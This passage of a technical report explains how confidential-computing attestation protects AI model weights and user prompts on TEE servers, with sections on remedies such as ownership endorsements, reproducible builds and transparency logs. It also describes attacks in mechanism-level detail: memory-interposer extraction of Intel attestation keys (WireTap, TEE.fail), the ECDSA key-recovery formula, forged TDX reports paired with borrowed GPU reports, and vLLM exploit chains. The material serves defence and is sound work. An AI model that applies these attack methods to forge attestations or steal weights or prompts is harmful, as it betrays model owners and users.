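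The verifier also has to know that a public key belongs to a real chip. To show this, manufacturers use certificates, which are signed statements about who or what a key belongs to. The certificates form a chain that starts with the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier obtains in advance. Each certificate contains the key needed to check the next.

For Intel TDX, *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes two small Intel programs that run inside SGX on the same server. The quoting enclave creates an attestation key and signs reports with it. The provisioning certification enclave checks the quoting enclave and signs its attestation key with the provisioning certification key (PCK). Intel issues the certificate for the PCK. A verifier follows the chain from Intel's root certificate to the PCK, then to the attestation key, and finally to the report.

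TDX customers therefore depend on SGX even if they never use it themselves. The signing keys are also in main memory while these programs use them, protected by the same deterministic encryption as everything else there. AMD's secure processor signs reports itself.

### Measured boot and the running hash

The hardware could hash a small program in one go, but a confidential VM starts in stages. Its firmware loads the operating system's kernel, which loads other software and eventually the inference program. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a register that software cannot overwrite. The only permitted change is

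R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

where R is the value in the register, m is the measurement of the next file, ‖ joins the two strings of bits, and H is a hash function.

A toy version with three-digit numbers shows how this works. Instead of using a real hash function, it multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0. In this example, someone has altered the kernel, which changes its measurement from 587 to 042.

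| File loaded | Genuine measurement | Register | Measurement with altered kernel | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Kernel | 587 | 221 | 042 | 676 |
| Inference program | 903 | 754 | 903 | 859 |

The inference program is the same in both cases, but the final value is 859 instead of 754, because every later value depends on the kernel's measurement. The final value also depends on the loading order, so loading the three genuine files with the last two swapped would give 234.

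The altered kernel can't erase its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before running the kernel, and the kernel can only add more values to the register. With the toy rule, it could still restore the expected value of 754 by adding a made-up measurement of 125, since 31 × 859 + 125 = 26,754, which ends in 754. A real TDX register has 384 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a value that would restore the expected one. Guessing would take around 2³⁸⁴ attempts.

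A verifier who sees 859 knows that something is different but not what, so the VM can also send a log that lists each file and its measurement. The log needs no signature, because the verifier can repeat the calculation and check the result against the value in the signed report.

TDX has one register for the VM's initial contents, normally its firmware, and four more that software can extend while the VM runs. By convention, three of these four cover the firmware's settings, the kernel with its startup options, and the applications. Rezabek and colleagues note that AMD's SEV-SNP records only a launch measurement and has no equivalent of these four registers. An operator on AMD who wants the report to cover the inference program therefore has to tie that program to the launch measurement. One way is to put the kernel's hash in the firmware, have the firmware refuse any other kernel, and have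 the approved kernel check the programs it loads.

Model weights are usually too large to be part of the initial image, so an attestation report covers them only if software already recognised by the verifier either hashes the weights file and records the result, or refuses to load a file with the wrong hash.

### From a random challenge to a decision

The verifier and the VM then go through the following steps:

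1. The verifier picks a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the VM.
2. Software in the VM asks the hardware for a report and passes along the nonce.
3. The hardware combines the nonce with the measurements, firmware versions and security settings, and signs the result.
4. The VM returns the report and its certificates through the host.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, then compares the other fields with the values it expects.

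The nonce prevents a host from replaying an old report. Without it, a host could save a report from a genuine server on Monday, start an altered server on Tuesday, and present Monday's report to every new user.

Five kinds of field matter most to someone who wants to send prompts or weights to a server:

| Field | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | What the verifier can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code measurement | Initial measurement and four runtime registers | Launch measurement | An altered inference program |
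| Firmware version | Security version numbers and a hash of the TDX module | Version of the secure processor's firmware | Missing security fixes |
| Security settings | Attributes of the VM and the TDX module | Guest policy | Debug mode |
| Caller-supplied data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | A replayed report |
| Chip identity | Number in the chip's certificate | Number in the report | A machine the verifier has not approved |

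The caller-supplied data can also include the hash of an encryption key, so that a user can encrypt a prompt for that particular VM.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a correct report is evidence that the remote system started with approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the TEE's design, how current the list of expected values is, and how the manufacturer handles keys and certificates. The report identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. It also leaves out the server's location and its operator's name, an omission that researchers have exploited.

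### Firmware status, revocation and time

To judge a firmware version, the verifier must compare it with the manufacturer's current list. Intel's attestation software does this and assigns each machine a status, such as "UpToDate". The verifier then has to decide how to treat machines with any other status. Rejecting every outdated machine on the day Intel publishes a fix could shut down much of a service while operators install it, but a long grace period leaves users exposed to a flaw that attackers can now read about.

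Firmware status doesn't help when someone has stolen a signing key, because the thief can put any firmware version in a forged report. The manufacturer then has to revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers have to find out about the revocation. NVIDIA runs an online service that verifiers can use to check each certificate. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in a GPU verification result, the verifier sends this service a nonce. The nonce prevents a host from replaying an answer from before the revocation.

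Revocation can also be slow. Sakurai notes that someone first has to report the compromise to the manufacturer, which may take time to act. If nobody notices the theft, the certificate stays valid.

Even a genuine report describes only the moment when the hardware signed it. Attestation usually happens only once, at startup, so an inference server that passes on Monday may serve users for weeks without another check. Suppose an intruder exploits a bug in the inference program on Wednesday. A new report on Thursday would probably look identical to Monday's, because the launch measurement covers the code that the VM loaded, not what has happened in memory since.

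Repeating the check is more useful when the rules for accepting a server have changed. If Intel announces a firmware flaw on Wednesday, a verifier that requests a new report on Thursday can reject the server. Repeating the check doesn't help much against attacks such as Fabricked, which can hide their changes from each new report.

### Attesting the GPU

A GPU needs its own report because the processor's measurements don't cover the GPU's firmware. The verifier usually runs inside the confidential VM. According to Gu and colleagues, it first collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It then replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain.

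The GPU has two certificates. One identifies the chip, and the other belongs to an attestation key that the GPU derives from measurements of its early firmware and hardware settings. The GPU signs its attestation report with this key. The report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

The verifier uses those versions to download the matching Reference Integrity Manifests, which are NVIDIA-signed files of expected measurements. It checks their signatures and compares the measurements one by one. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

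A match with NVIDIA's published reference values proves that the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released. Much of that firmware is closed source, so customers can't check for themselves what it does. They also depend on NVIDIA to publish those values honestly.

Customers can either have NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service make the comparison or run a local verifier themselves. The online service returns a signed result, and NVIDIA says the service runs in an attested TEE. NVIDIA recommends this option in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. A local verifier also depends on NVIDIA. Intel (2026), whose Trust Authority service can check processors and GPUs together, explains that its local GPU verifier still gets the reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. It only removes the need to call NVIDIA's attestation service each time.

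In practice, the difference mostly affects outages and privacy. If NVIDIA's attestation service is down, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result, and an operator may be unable to start new servers. According to its privacy notice, NVIDIA also collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU, so it can learn something about where and when customers use their machines. The "most secure" label seems slightly overstated, since a local verifier inside an attested VM still relies on NVIDIA for the same keys and reference values.

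### Tying the GPU to the VM

Two valid reports don't prove that the GPU and the VM are working together. Suppose a user sends a nonce to a dishonest provider. The provider forwards it to a genuine H100 in another building, gets a fresh report, and presents it alongside a report from its own server. The nonce proves that the GPU report is new, but not that the user's prompt will go to that GPU.

None of the fields listed in *GPU Claims* identifies a confidential VM. An optional field describes the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, which could help a verifier check a group of GPUs but doesn't link the group to a VM. Intel's combined attestation puts the evidence from the processor and the GPUs into one signed result, but that can't by itself show that the hardware is connected.

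The GPU's proof depends on the processor's proof through the software inside the VM. A well-designed inference server checks its GPU before use, opens the encrypted session with that same GPU, and sends it nothing if the check fails. A remote user who recognises the VM's measurement in the processor's report knows that the VM runs software that does this. If an attacker can forge that report, the user has no evidence that the checking software exists, and the attacker can present a genuine report from a GPU that the VM isn't using.

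### WireTap

In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an attack called WireTap to show that outsiders could obtain the keys that sign Intel processors' attestation reports. They used a passive interposer, which only records memory traffic, on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. They built it from second-hand electronics and slowed the memory connection so that their equipment could keep up. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

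Deterministic encryption is a modest problem for prompts, which have too many possible values for an observer to list. It is a much bigger problem for the signing software. Intel's attestation keys use a signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the program chooses a new secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

where d is the private key, z is the hash of the message, n is a public constant, and r is a number calculated from k. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula:

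d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

Everything on the right except k is public, so learning k for just one signature reveals the private key.

To calculate r, the program multiplies a fixed point on a curve by k. It saves time by processing several bits of k at once and looking up the corresponding result in a table. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has only 16 entries. An observer can build a dictionary of ciphertexts for those entries and recognise which one the program uses at each step. Each entry reveals four bits, so 64 steps would reveal all of a 256-bit k.

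### TEE.fail and fully updated machines

Intel's newer servers use DDR5 memory, which was faster and harder to tap. In October 2025, five of the WireTap researchers and a new colleague published TEE.fail, which extended the attack to DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in their poster *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but that they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Goodin (2025) reports in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase.

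The equipment could monitor only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels, to enable SGX or TDX. The attackers therefore worked out how the processor spreads addresses across the modules, then changed the server's operating system to send the data they wanted to the module they were monitoring. They also repeatedly cleared the processor's caches to force the data onto the memory wires, and paused the protected program at the right moments to record it.

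Chuang and colleagues targeted the provisioning certification enclave because both SGX and TDX reports depend on it. They extracted the provisioning certification key (PCK) from a machine with "UpToDate" status and used it to sign their own attestation keys, which had never been inside Intel's quoting enclave. With those keys they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer. Updates would not have protected the machine. The researchers say Intel told them that no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory.

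The attack on AMD had a narrower effect. On a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding turned on, the researchers extracted a signing key that the OpenSSL library was using inside a confidential VM. This exposed a customer's secret on the machine under attack, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. In 2026, the separate Infinity Fabric attacks produced forged AMD reports through software.

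The researchers tested their forged Intel reports on copies of real services to avoid harming the originals. BuilderNet, a network that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, accepts new operators that present a valid TDX report. A dishonest operator with a forged report could join, obtain the network's configuration secrets and read customers' confidential transactions.

The attack on dstack is closer to AI serving. This software runs applications in TDX VMs and supports NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The team combined a forged TDX report with a genuine GPU report borrowed from another computer, then ran a programming notebook service and a chat interface for a language model, both without a TEE. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation. The researchers noted that they didn't need to own a GPU. A user of such a chat service would see a successful check while the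 operator read every message.

Adding the VM's identity to the GPU's report would make the report harder to borrow, but it would not have protected these users. The prompt reaches the VM first, so the operator of a fake VM can read it before passing it on to a real, correctly attested GPU.

### How one stolen key affects other machines

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models on the grounds that cloud companies guard their buildings. This is reasonable when the attacker has to install a board in the machine whose data they want to steal. It is much less reasonable for stolen signing keys, because the attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key elsewhere.

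Most verifiers accept any machine with a valid certificate from the manufacturer. A model owner might run its weights on 10,000 well-guarded servers and use a key server that sends the decryption key to each new machine that presents the right measurement. An attacker with a PCK from one home server can forge a report with that measurement, request the key, and decrypt a copy of the weights without entering the data centre. The genuine servers all still work correctly, but guarding them no longer keeps the weights secret because every copy is the same.

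To obtain prompts, the attacker also needs users to connect to the false server. An outsider may find that difficult, but the provider decides where each request goes. A dishonest provider could keep most of its servers genuine and send selected users to a false one.

Secret Network, a blockchain platform that relied on SGX, had a similar problem because all its servers used one master key to protect confidential transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one server's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key. They didn't need a forged report, so better protection for Intel's signing keys would not have been enough to stop them. A service that gives every server the same long-lived key takes the same risk.

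### The manufacturers' responses

Intel acknowledged that TEE.fail affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but neither Intel nor AMD changed its position on physical attacks. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection against attacks on memory would bring significant trade-offs in total cost of ownership, and that Intel was looking for a better balance. AMD said that SEV-SNP can help against someone who removes memory modules and reads them, but not against interposers in a running server. It pointed to the other layers of security in a modern data centre.

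NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. Physical controls do help, but citing TDX is a weak answer to TEE.fail because the researchers had just forged TDX attestations. Goodin found that NVIDIA had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

### Proving who controls a machine

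Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told Goodin that users can't tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement". Most of the proposed remedies are ways to check where the server is, since a full repair needs new processors. The researchers do suggest one software repair, storing a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of sensitive data so that ciphertexts stop repeating. This doubles the memory the data needs, so it could work for a few signing keys but would take a lot of extra memory for a large model.

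The simplest remedy for a stolen PCK is for verifiers to accept reports only from an approved list of processors. The key's certificate identifies the chip it came from, so a report forged with that key is tied to the attacker's machine, and the verifier will reject it if that machine is not on the list. After WireTap, Secret Network adopted a list of trusted machines and stopped accepting new ones.

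A user of a cloud service can't compile such a list, so other proposals have the owner sign a statement for each machine. Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, is a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). The verifier checks that the platform's identity in the statement matches the one in the attestation evidence. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors with ordinary certificates.

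Rezabek and colleagues take a different approach, called Data Center Execution Assurance. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that keeps its own record of how a machine started. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the verifier links it to the TDX report by checking that both contain matching boot measurements. The approach needs runtime registers like those in TDX, which SEV-SNP lacks.

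| Remedy | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved chips | The service or its users | Any with a readable chip identity | Someone has to maintain it |
| AMD's cloud-specific signing key (VLEK) | Cloud company registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Meant for cloud companies |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Owner, or someone acting for it | SGX and TDX | Intel only |
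| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA | Still a prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Cloud company | TDX in the prototype | Also relies on a TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations jointly | Any with a readable chip identity | Costly registration and a majority vote |

Sakurai, whose comparison supplies much of this table, emphasises speed. TEE Anchor adds about 5 milliseconds to a check, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for reading a TPM. The difference probably matters little for AI services, since attestation took 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat in Hazy Research's system.

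How quickly an owner can withdraw a statement seems more important. TEE Anchor includes a revocation list. Intel's format has no built-in revocation channel, and its software gives each endorsement a default lifetime of five years. If an owner sells a server after two years, its endorsement could remain valid for three more, unless the owner chose a shorter lifetime or verifiers learn of the sale some other way. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes for this reason.

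Ownership statements also fail if someone attacked the machine before the owner installed it. An attacker could extract the key while the server was in transit, then use it after the cloud company had endorsed the chip. Sakurai suggests that owners reset the platform's identity when they deploy it, if the hardware allows this. After deployment, a dishonest employee or a government order could still defeat the statement.

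All of these remedies again require some trust in the operator. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue from attacking its own machines than it could gain. *Attestable Audit* (2026) likewise recommends hosting with a third party that has no reason to cheat either side. That arrangement suits a developer who rents servers from a large cloud company. If the developer runs the model in its own data centre, an ownership statement shows only that the machine belongs to the company whose access users wanted to rule out.

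## From a measured hash to code that people have checked

A remote user can use attestation to check that a server loaded a program with a certain hash, but not whether that program is malicious or has bugs.

A provider that secretly alters its inference program to copy prompts fails attestation if users know the genuine program's hash. But if the provider publishes the altered program's hash as the expected one, every check passes while the provider collects the prompts, because users got the expected hash from the party they wanted to check. Poll and Meyer say in *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* that expected values often come from a third party and that users have no way to audit their origin.

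An image that contains no code for logging prompts can still end up logging them. Before WhatsApp launched Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' messages in AMD confidential VMs, the security firm Trail of Bits audited it. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the hardware took its measurement before the VM loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used it to load code that logged every message, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now restricts the characters these variables may contain and checks for LD_PRELOAD by name.

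The auditors found a similar gap in the ACPI tables, which the host supplies to describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to any memory address and used it to read messages or keys. Meta changed the bootloader so that altered tables now change the measurement. A reviewer therefore has to find out which inputs the measurement leaves out, as well as what the measured code does.

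### Opening the source code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties audit the source code. If only the model owner and the service provider can see it, the owner can check that the program does not leak weights and the provider can check that it does not leak customers' data, but users have to trust them. Open source lets users check the code themselves or rely on an expert of their choice.

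A company can publish this code and still keep its model secret, because the code is only a loader. It contains none of the model owner's secrets and receives the encrypted weights after it starts.

Auditors may miss a flaw. They also read source code, while the server runs a binary compiled from it. Whoever controls the build can add code that appears in no published file. An attacker who breaks into the build machine can put malicious code where the weights and prompts are in plaintext. Even without a break-in, the other parties have to trust whichever party builds the image.

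Some builders publish a software bill of materials, which lists the components in an image. Red Hat (2026) points out that a builder could list only harmless components and still put malware in the image.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets the same output, bit for bit. Others can then build their own copies of a published image and compare them with it. If someone tampered with the published image, it won't match their copies. An auditor can also compute the expected measurement from their own copy and compare it with a server's attestation report, without relying on the operator for the hash.

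Most software doesn't build reproducibly by default. Build tools may record the current time, store files in whatever order the disk returns them, or download the newest version of a library. Any of these can change the output and therefore the hash, so developers have to set timestamps to a fixed value, sort the files, and specify the exact version of every input. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, many builds compile the program, assemble a container image, and package that image for the TEE. All three stages must be reproducible.

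Flashbots' *Building Trust Through Reproducibility* describes mkosi, a tool that produces identical disk images from identical inputs and lists every Debian package in them. Flashbots offers several levels of verification because some users can spend more time on it than others.

Few large AI services let outsiders fully rebuild their server images. *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares several designs for confidential inference, reports that Apple publishes its server images for inspection but not everything needed to rebuild them, and that Google publishes neither binaries nor source code. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not fully reproduce WhatsApp's image either. *OpenPcc* does not cover Tinfoil, the company where Verma and Drean work. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* states that the company's VM image is reproducible byte for byte.

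Firmware can be an obstacle even for a provider that publishes all its own code, because the cloud company often supplies the firmware. According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, customers can compute the firmware's measurement if its build is reproducible, as on AWS, or if they can bring their own firmware. Otherwise they have to trust a hash they can't explain, and can check only that it stays the same.

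### Trust in the compiler and other build tools

With a reproducible build, users no longer depend on a single build machine, because an attacker would have to compromise every machine that rebuilds the image. They still depend on whatever those machines share, such as a compiler. If that compiler adds a backdoor to every program, everyone who uses it gets the same backdoored image with the same hash. Getting a different hash from another compiler doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since two honest compilers usually produce different bytes from the same source.

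Ready-made packages cause the same problem. A rebuild can show that an image contains a particular Debian package, but someone else compiled that package, and the auditor has to check it separately.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about tools for building SGX programs, which the build process downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced the tools with malicious versions. Checking each tool against a known hash prevents such replacement but doesn't protect against flaws in the original tool. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes another precaution, waiting to adopt new versions of some dependencies so that their maintainers have time to withdraw a malicious release.

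### Comparing binaries when a rebuild doesn't match

If a build isn't reproducible, an auditor can compile the source code and use a tool such as BinDiff to compare the result with the published binary. The tool matches functions in the two files by their structure and highlights the ones that differ. An auditor can quickly dismiss a different timestamp, but a function that exists only in the published binary needs an explanation.

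This is skilled work, and the auditor has to repeat it for every release. The result is also a judgement, unlike a comparison of two hashes, which either match or don't. A malicious change could be as small as a missing length check, which an auditor might mistake for a compiler optimisation.

As a third option, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using a binary that an independent project has built and others have already checked. Each party then avoids repeating the work but has to make sure that someone really did it.

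### Public logs

Users won't rebuild an operating system before every chat, and auditors can check only the versions they know about. A dishonest operator could show auditors a clean version, but give one journalist's software the hash of a different version and send the journalist's prompts to that one.

A transparency log is a public list that allows new entries but no changes or deletions. The user's software refuses to connect unless the server's measured hash is in the log, so an operator that wants to run a malicious version of the code has to publish its hash where anyone can see it.

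Many logs enforce this with a Merkle tree, which hashes entries together in groups, then hashes the results together in the same way until one root hash remains. The log's operator signs the root. A short list of hashes can prove that an entry belongs to the tree, and another can prove that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. If people compare the roots they receive, they can detect a deleted entry or a log that shows different lists to different users.

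Some logs offer weaker guarantees. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) says that Cloudflare keeps the log for its system, and a footnote adds that the log is a simple list without a Merkle tree. Users therefore have to trust Cloudflare to maintain it honestly. This is still better than trusting Meta alone, since the two companies would have to cooperate to hide a version of the software.

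Tinfoil has GitHub's servers build each release and record the expected measurements in Sigstore, a public log. Each time a customer connects, software on their device compares those measurements with the attestation report. Tinfoil acknowledges that the log proves which binary GitHub built but doesn't prove that it matches the source code. Customers who never rebuild the image therefore rely on GitHub's build machines and on other people to check them.

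A log entry is also of little use to outsiders who can't get the software it refers to. Meta releases its binaries to eligible researchers, but may delay a binary's release, typically for up to 90 days, if the binary contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet announced. During the delay, researchers can see that a new version exists but can't examine it.

Old versions with known flaws stay in the log, so the user's software needs a way to reject them. Meta's log entries for VM images expire after a few weeks, and its entries for models expire after months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

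Finally, users have to trust the software on their own device, because it performs all these checks. A provider could send an update that skips them. Tinfoil publishes its client code and has GitHub sign a public record of its npm and PyPI releases, so such an update would leave evidence.

### Proving which model answered

The weights usually load after the launch measurement, so a generic loader has the same hash whichever model it runs. A provider could pass attestation and then serve a smaller model than the customer paid for, or save money by serving a quantised copy, in which the weights are rounded to fewer bits.

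Tinfoil (2026) prevents this with a system called Modelwrap. It puts the weights on a read-only disk image, divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes, and computes a 32-byte hash of each. These hashes fill new blocks, 128 to a block, which Modelwrap hashes in turn until it reaches a single root hash. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34.2 million data blocks. Above them are 267,029 blocks of hashes, then 2,087, then 17, then one. The hashes take up

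1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.8%

of the size of the weights, which matches the overhead that Tinfoil measured.

Tinfoil's architecture document explains how the attestation report comes to cover the root hash:

1. Tinfoil writes the root hash into a configuration file.
2. It puts the hash of that file into the kernel's startup options, which the processor measures at launch.
3. When the VM starts, measured software checks the configuration file against this hash.
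4. Each time the inference program reads weights from the disk, a Linux component called dm-verity checks the block against the root hash. If they don't match, the read fails.

The report therefore commits the server to particular weights before it loads any. Checking every read matters because the host controls the disk and could otherwise replace the weights between an initial check and a later read.

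Loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with these checks. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed.

For a public model, anyone can download the same weights, compute the root hash and compare it with the attested one. If the weights are secret, users can only tell from the hash whether the model has changed since they last checked. The hash doesn't show that the model behaves well in either case, since a model that learned harmful behavior in training also has a valid hash. The model's answers also depend on settings outside the weights, such as hidden instructions and the maximum prompt length, so the measurement has to cover those settings.

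Fixing the model's files also protects the rest of the server, because some of them can contain code. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) reported that WhatsApp's servers loaded models from pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. Meta now uses a safer format.

The inference program vLLM had a related flaw. *CVE-2026-22807 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says that some versions ran Python code from a model's folder at startup without checking whether the operator had allowed it. A host that supplied an unverified model to such a server could have run its own code inside the TEE. Version 0.14.0 fixed this, but NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes another way for a malicious model to run code when Python is in optimised mode, which skips the type of check that vLLM was using. Version 0.22.0 fixed this second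 flaw.

### Flaws inside the protected VM

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the operating system, GPU drivers, libraries or inference program may get inside the TEE without attacking the hardware.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* describes one such flaw in vLLM. When a user sent an invalid image, vLLM returned an error containing a memory address. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses so that attackers can't predict them, but this leak reduced the possibilities from about 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could then exploit a second flaw, in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images, to run commands on the server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an attacker needed only to send a request with a malicious video link to a server running a video model, and a default installation didn't require users to log in. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3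 until the fix in 0.14.1.

On a confidential VM, an attack like this can defeat all three hardware properties. The attacker's commands run inside the TEE, so memory encryption doesn't stop them, and they could read other users' prompts and perhaps copy the weights. With enough privileges, the attacker could also attach a debugger from inside the VM, and a new attestation report would still show the approved measurements.

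The provider's own staff could also exploit the flaw by sending a request as a customer, which would give them the access that the hardware is supposed to deny them.

A reproducible build does not protect against this flaw, because everyone who rebuilds an affected version gets the same vulnerable code and the same hash. The *OpenPcc* prototype used vLLM 0.8.5, one of the affected versions, but attackers probably could not reach the flaw because the prototype served a text-only model.

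### Making the image smaller

Developers can reduce the number of possible flaws by removing software the server doesn't need. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the required libraries. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* limits the image to the inference server, the attestation software, GPU libraries and a few startup and monitoring components, and disables remote login. *OpenPcc* also leaves out the command shell and the package manager, so an intruder has fewer tools.

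Poll reports in *Constellation 💖 mkosi* that one release of Constellation, a system for running containers in confidential VMs, cut its image from about 400 packages to 200 and from 10 gigabytes to 600 megabytes. Inference images are harder to shrink. Tinfoil uses a reduced version of Ubuntu because GPU workloads need its wide range of drivers and packages.

Meta removed unnecessary dependencies from vLLM and limited extra kernel modules to the GPU drivers. It also removed the VM's network interfaces, leaving a few controlled channels to the host. NCC Group, which also audited the system, had found unnecessary interfaces that a compromised host could have used to extract data, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Closing them makes theft harder, but an attacker who takes over the inference program might still hide stolen data in its answers.

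Removing image and video decoders from a text-only server would block the attack on vLLM described above. But the server still needs the inference program, which has to process input from strangers. Developers have to patch its flaws quickly, and every patch changes the hash. Meta releases a new base image every week to include the latest kernel fixes, so auditors who approved last week's image have not yet checked the one now running. Reproducible builds let auditors confirm that the new image comes from the published source and then review only what has changed.

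## Releasing model weights and prompts only to attested hardware

An attestation report protects a secret only if someone withholds the secret until they have checked the report. The model owner can enforce this by encrypting the weights so that only a TEE with an acceptable report can decrypt them, and the user can do the same with the prompt. The host that carries the messages then sees only ciphertext.

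### How a new server gets the weights

Before deployment, the model owner encrypts the weights with a random data key and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that attackers can copy these files, so the secrecy of the weights depends on the key. The owner encrypts, or wraps, the data key with another key held in a key management service (KMS), which stores encryption keys and controls who may use them. The KMS therefore processes only the 32-byte data key, however large the model is.

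The size of the weights can still lead to encryption mistakes. AES-GCM numbers its 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter, so it can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes under one initialisation vector. The owner of a 140-gigabyte model has to split it into at least three pieces, each with its own vector. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that implementers are more likely to exceed a cipher's limits with weights than with most other data.

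When a new server starts, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. The host starts the confidential VM and gives it the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.
2. Software in the VM creates a temporary key pair. The private key stays in the VM's protected memory.
3. The KMS sends a nonce, and the VM asks the hardware for a report that covers both the nonce and the temporary public key.
4. The VM sends the report, the public key and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
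5. The KMS verifies the report and compares the measurements, firmware versions and debug settings with its policy.
6. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and returns it.
7. The VM recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, the VM then encrypts the weights again to send them to the GPU. The KMS releases the data key to the CPU's TEE, so it can't rely on a GPU attestation report alone.

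The public key has to be part of the signed report. If the VM merely sent it alongside, the host could forward the genuine report with its own public key, and the KMS would approve the TEE but encrypt the data key for the attacker. One way to prevent this is to fill the report's 64-byte caller-supplied field with

D = H(nonce ‖ public key)

where H is a hash function with a 64-byte output. The KMS knows both inputs and computes D for itself. A host that substitutes another key gets a different D, and it can't put that value into the report without the hardware's signing key. The code in the VM must also refuse to request reports for keys that it didn't create, or the host could simply ask it to vouch for the attacker's key.

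The VM also needs to verify the KMS's identity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host is well placed to intercept the connection between them if the VM's software doesn't validate certificates properly. A fake KMS could not unwrap the real data key, but it could supply a key for other weights, making the server run the attacker's model.

Companies have begun to turn this exchange into standard software. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with Tinfoil on shipping weights as encrypted container images, which the server decrypts only inside the TEE. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a model's builder sign the conditions under which a customer's server may decrypt the model. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI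 weights to approved hardware* (2026), OPAQUE ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public test suite has 91 cases, but it uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU, so a developer whose code passes knows that it follows the rules but still has to test the actual machine.

### Encrypting a prompt to the TEE

TLS encrypts traffic between a user's device and the server it connects to. For a large web service, that is usually a front-end server, which checks the user's account and forwards the request to a server with GPUs. The front end decrypts the prompt, so the provider can read it there even if the GPU server is a flawless TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say encrypting the prompt again on its way into the TEE is pointless, since the provider already has access to it.

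To stay secret, the prompt must be decrypted only inside the TEE. Software on the user's device requests an attestation report, checks it, and takes the TEE's public key from it. The software then encrypts the prompt with a random message key and encrypts the message key with the TEE's public key. The front end can check the account and forward the request, but it can't read the prompt. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model, and encrypts the answer with the message key.

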